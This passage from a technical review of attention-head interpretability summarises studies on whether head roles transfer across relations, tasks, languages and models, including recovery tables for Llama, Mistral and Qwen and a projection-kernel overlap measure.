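Roles can also transfer to different degrees. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies heads that make a model repeat an irrelevant word from earlier in the prompt. For example, beginning a prompt with "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" can make the model more likely to answer "Tokyo" to a question about the capital of China.

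The study covers 19 relations in four families. "A banana is yellow" and "a coin is round", for instance, express two relations in the attribute family. For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the right answer, then removed those heads on prompts for the other relations.

1. Calculate the score gap, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the irrelevant one.
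2. Let D be the amount by which the irrelevant sentence reduces the gap.
3. Remove the heads and divide the resulting increase in the gap by D. A recovery of 1 means that the removal exactly undoes the damage.
4. Subtract the average recovery for that target relation over all 19 sets of heads, because some relations are easier to repair than others.

| Heads found on | Recovery relative to the target's average | Increase in score gap |
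|---|---|---|
| A relation in another family | −0.054 | 2.80 |
| Another relation in the same family | +0.069 | 3.16 |
| The same relation | +0.512 | 4.72 |

The negative figure means that heads from other families did slightly worse than average. They still increased the score gap by 2.80, so transfer didn't fail. Before subtracting the average, recovery was 0.84 with heads from another family and 0.96 with heads from another relation in the same family. The same-family advantage is therefore small, and its 95% confidence interval (0.003 to 0.236) only just excludes zero. Random sets of heads didn't help.

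Much of the transfer seems to come from heads that many relations share. When Zheng and Shi searched on a mixture of relations, they found 80 heads. On average, 33 of these were also in the set for a single relation, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. They also point out that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets, but this is weaker evidence, since about 63 would do so if the sets were random.

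Rewording the prompts while keeping the same relations also affected recovery, which fell by 11% for the association family and by 44% for taxonomy (facts such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird"). A head's role can therefore depend partly on phrasing that a researcher didn't intend to test.

This study shows that a set of heads that promote copying can include some that work for nearly every relation and others that help mainly with one, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a role transfers. The study did not test whether heads in text classifiers follow the same pattern.

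### Applying one operation to different material

Some heads perform the same operation in different prompts but select different things. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of heads that help language models pick items from a list. The heads' queries represent the condition an item must meet. If the prompt asks for the fruit among "bus, apple, chair", the query would represent something like "is a fruit".

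Sen Sharma and colleagues extracted this condition and applied it to other collections, including lists in a different format or language, and to other tasks. This is stronger evidence of a general role than similar attention maps would be, because the representation still worked after they moved it to a new context.

The same models can also filter a list by checking each item as they read it and storing the result in that item's vector as a flag. A later head can then find the right item by its flag, without representing the condition itself. A filter head might therefore seem to lose its role on a new task because the model has used this other strategy.

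Counting which words such a head attends to would be misleading, because the head would look like a fruit head on prompts about fruit and a vehicle head on prompts about vehicles. Feucht and colleagues compare their text-reading heads to filter heads because both attend to different things depending on the question.

### Translation heads in different languages

Translation lets researchers change the language while keeping the task the same. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (*The Interlingua Hypothesis*, 2026) looked for heads that help a model produce the right translation, using all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages. They compared each head's output when the prompt contained the matching source sentence with its output when the prompt contained a different one, and estimated how much this change affected the probability of the correct translation.

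In Llama 3.1 8B, a few heads ranked among the top 20 for all 56 language pairs. A head picked at random would have about a 2% chance of ranking that high for any one pair. The direction of a head's effect was also nearly always the same across pairs, so a head that favoured correct translations in one pair usually did so in the others.

The translation heads also contributed to other tasks. For each target language, Brinton and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with their averages. This reduced translation quality about twice as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, again more than replacing the outputs of random heads did. It had a smaller effect on judging whether sentences were grammatical.

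Agreement across languages can be weaker when the role is more specific. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied words that a model needs context to translate correctly, such as English "it", which can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the noun it refers to. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a relevant word and measured whether the model got better at preferring the right translation over wrong ones.

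For one of the models, EuroLLM 1.7B, they compared the heads that stood out in translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They used two measures, average attention to the relevant words and the gain in accuracy from forced attention. On each measure, a head stood out if its score was more than half the highest for that language.

For gender, the languages had many heads in common when heads were judged by average attention, but far fewer when they were judged by gain in accuracy. This difference could be partly noise, because small gains in accuracy are harder to measure reliably than average attention. The overlap was large by both criteria for auxiliary verbs, as in "I did", where the translation may need a verb that the English leaves out.

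When the model was about to write a word whose gender depended on context, head 9 in layer 14 attended strongly to the corresponding English word in all four target languages. Judged by attention alone, its role carries over very well between languages. But when Maka and colleagues set this attention to values between 1% and 99%, accuracy didn't change significantly. They suggest that accuracy doesn't depend on this head because other heads attend to similar words.

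The same study found heads that improved accuracy when they attended to several kinds of relevant word, across languages and types of ambiguity. All four models had at least one such head. Maka and colleagues suspect that these heads pass on information useful for more than one of the problems, but they haven't identified what that information is.

### Similar roles in different models

Many of the roles in these studies appear in more than one model family. Yang and colleagues found recognition and learning heads in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. Feucht and colleagues found text-reading heads in all four models they studied.

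Zheng and Shi repeated their experiments on two other models. The table shows recovery relative to heads from another family, whose recovery is set to 1.

| Model | Another relation in the same family | The same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 1.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.24 | 1.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.23 | 1.61 |

All three models show the same order, and in each the mixed search found a core of heads that also appeared in the narrower searches. The same division of work recurs across the models, but the results don't match any particular head in Llama with one in Mistral.

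Finding such matches is difficult because each model has its own vector space, so heads with the same role can have completely different weights. One possible approach is to look at how heads connect to others in their own model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far the directions that one head writes coincide with those that a later head reads:

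overlap = Σ cos²θᵢ

The θᵢ are the angles between the two sets of directions, paired so that the closest come first. In GPT-2 small, the overlap can range from 0 to 64, and it would average about 5.3 for two random sets.

In both GPT-2 small and a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found large overlaps between what some previous-token heads write and what induction heads use to compute their keys. An induction head can use this connection to find the right token to attend to. Researchers can use such connections to identify pairs of heads by what they do together, regardless of the heads' numbers. The overlap measure also worked for heads with known roles in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

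Comparisons between model families don't show how much a head's role depends on the random seed, because they use one trained copy of each model. Zheng and Shi repeated part of their study with three seeds, but the seeds affected the search for heads, not the training of the model. Prasanna and colleagues changed the seed for fine-tuning but started from the same pretrained BERT each time. Two BERTs pretrained separately could differ more.

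Such differences could arise during training if heads start out about equally important and chance helps determine which ones become more important. Michel and colleagues found that all heads in a small German–English translation model were about equally important during the first two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the translation score.

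A practical way to test whether a head's role is stable in a text classifier is to fine-tune several copies with different random seeds and measure the same head's attention, output and effect on the predicted category in each. If its attention stays the same but its effect varies, the head probably has a stable role that other heads can take over. If its attention varies too, the role may be specific to one training run.
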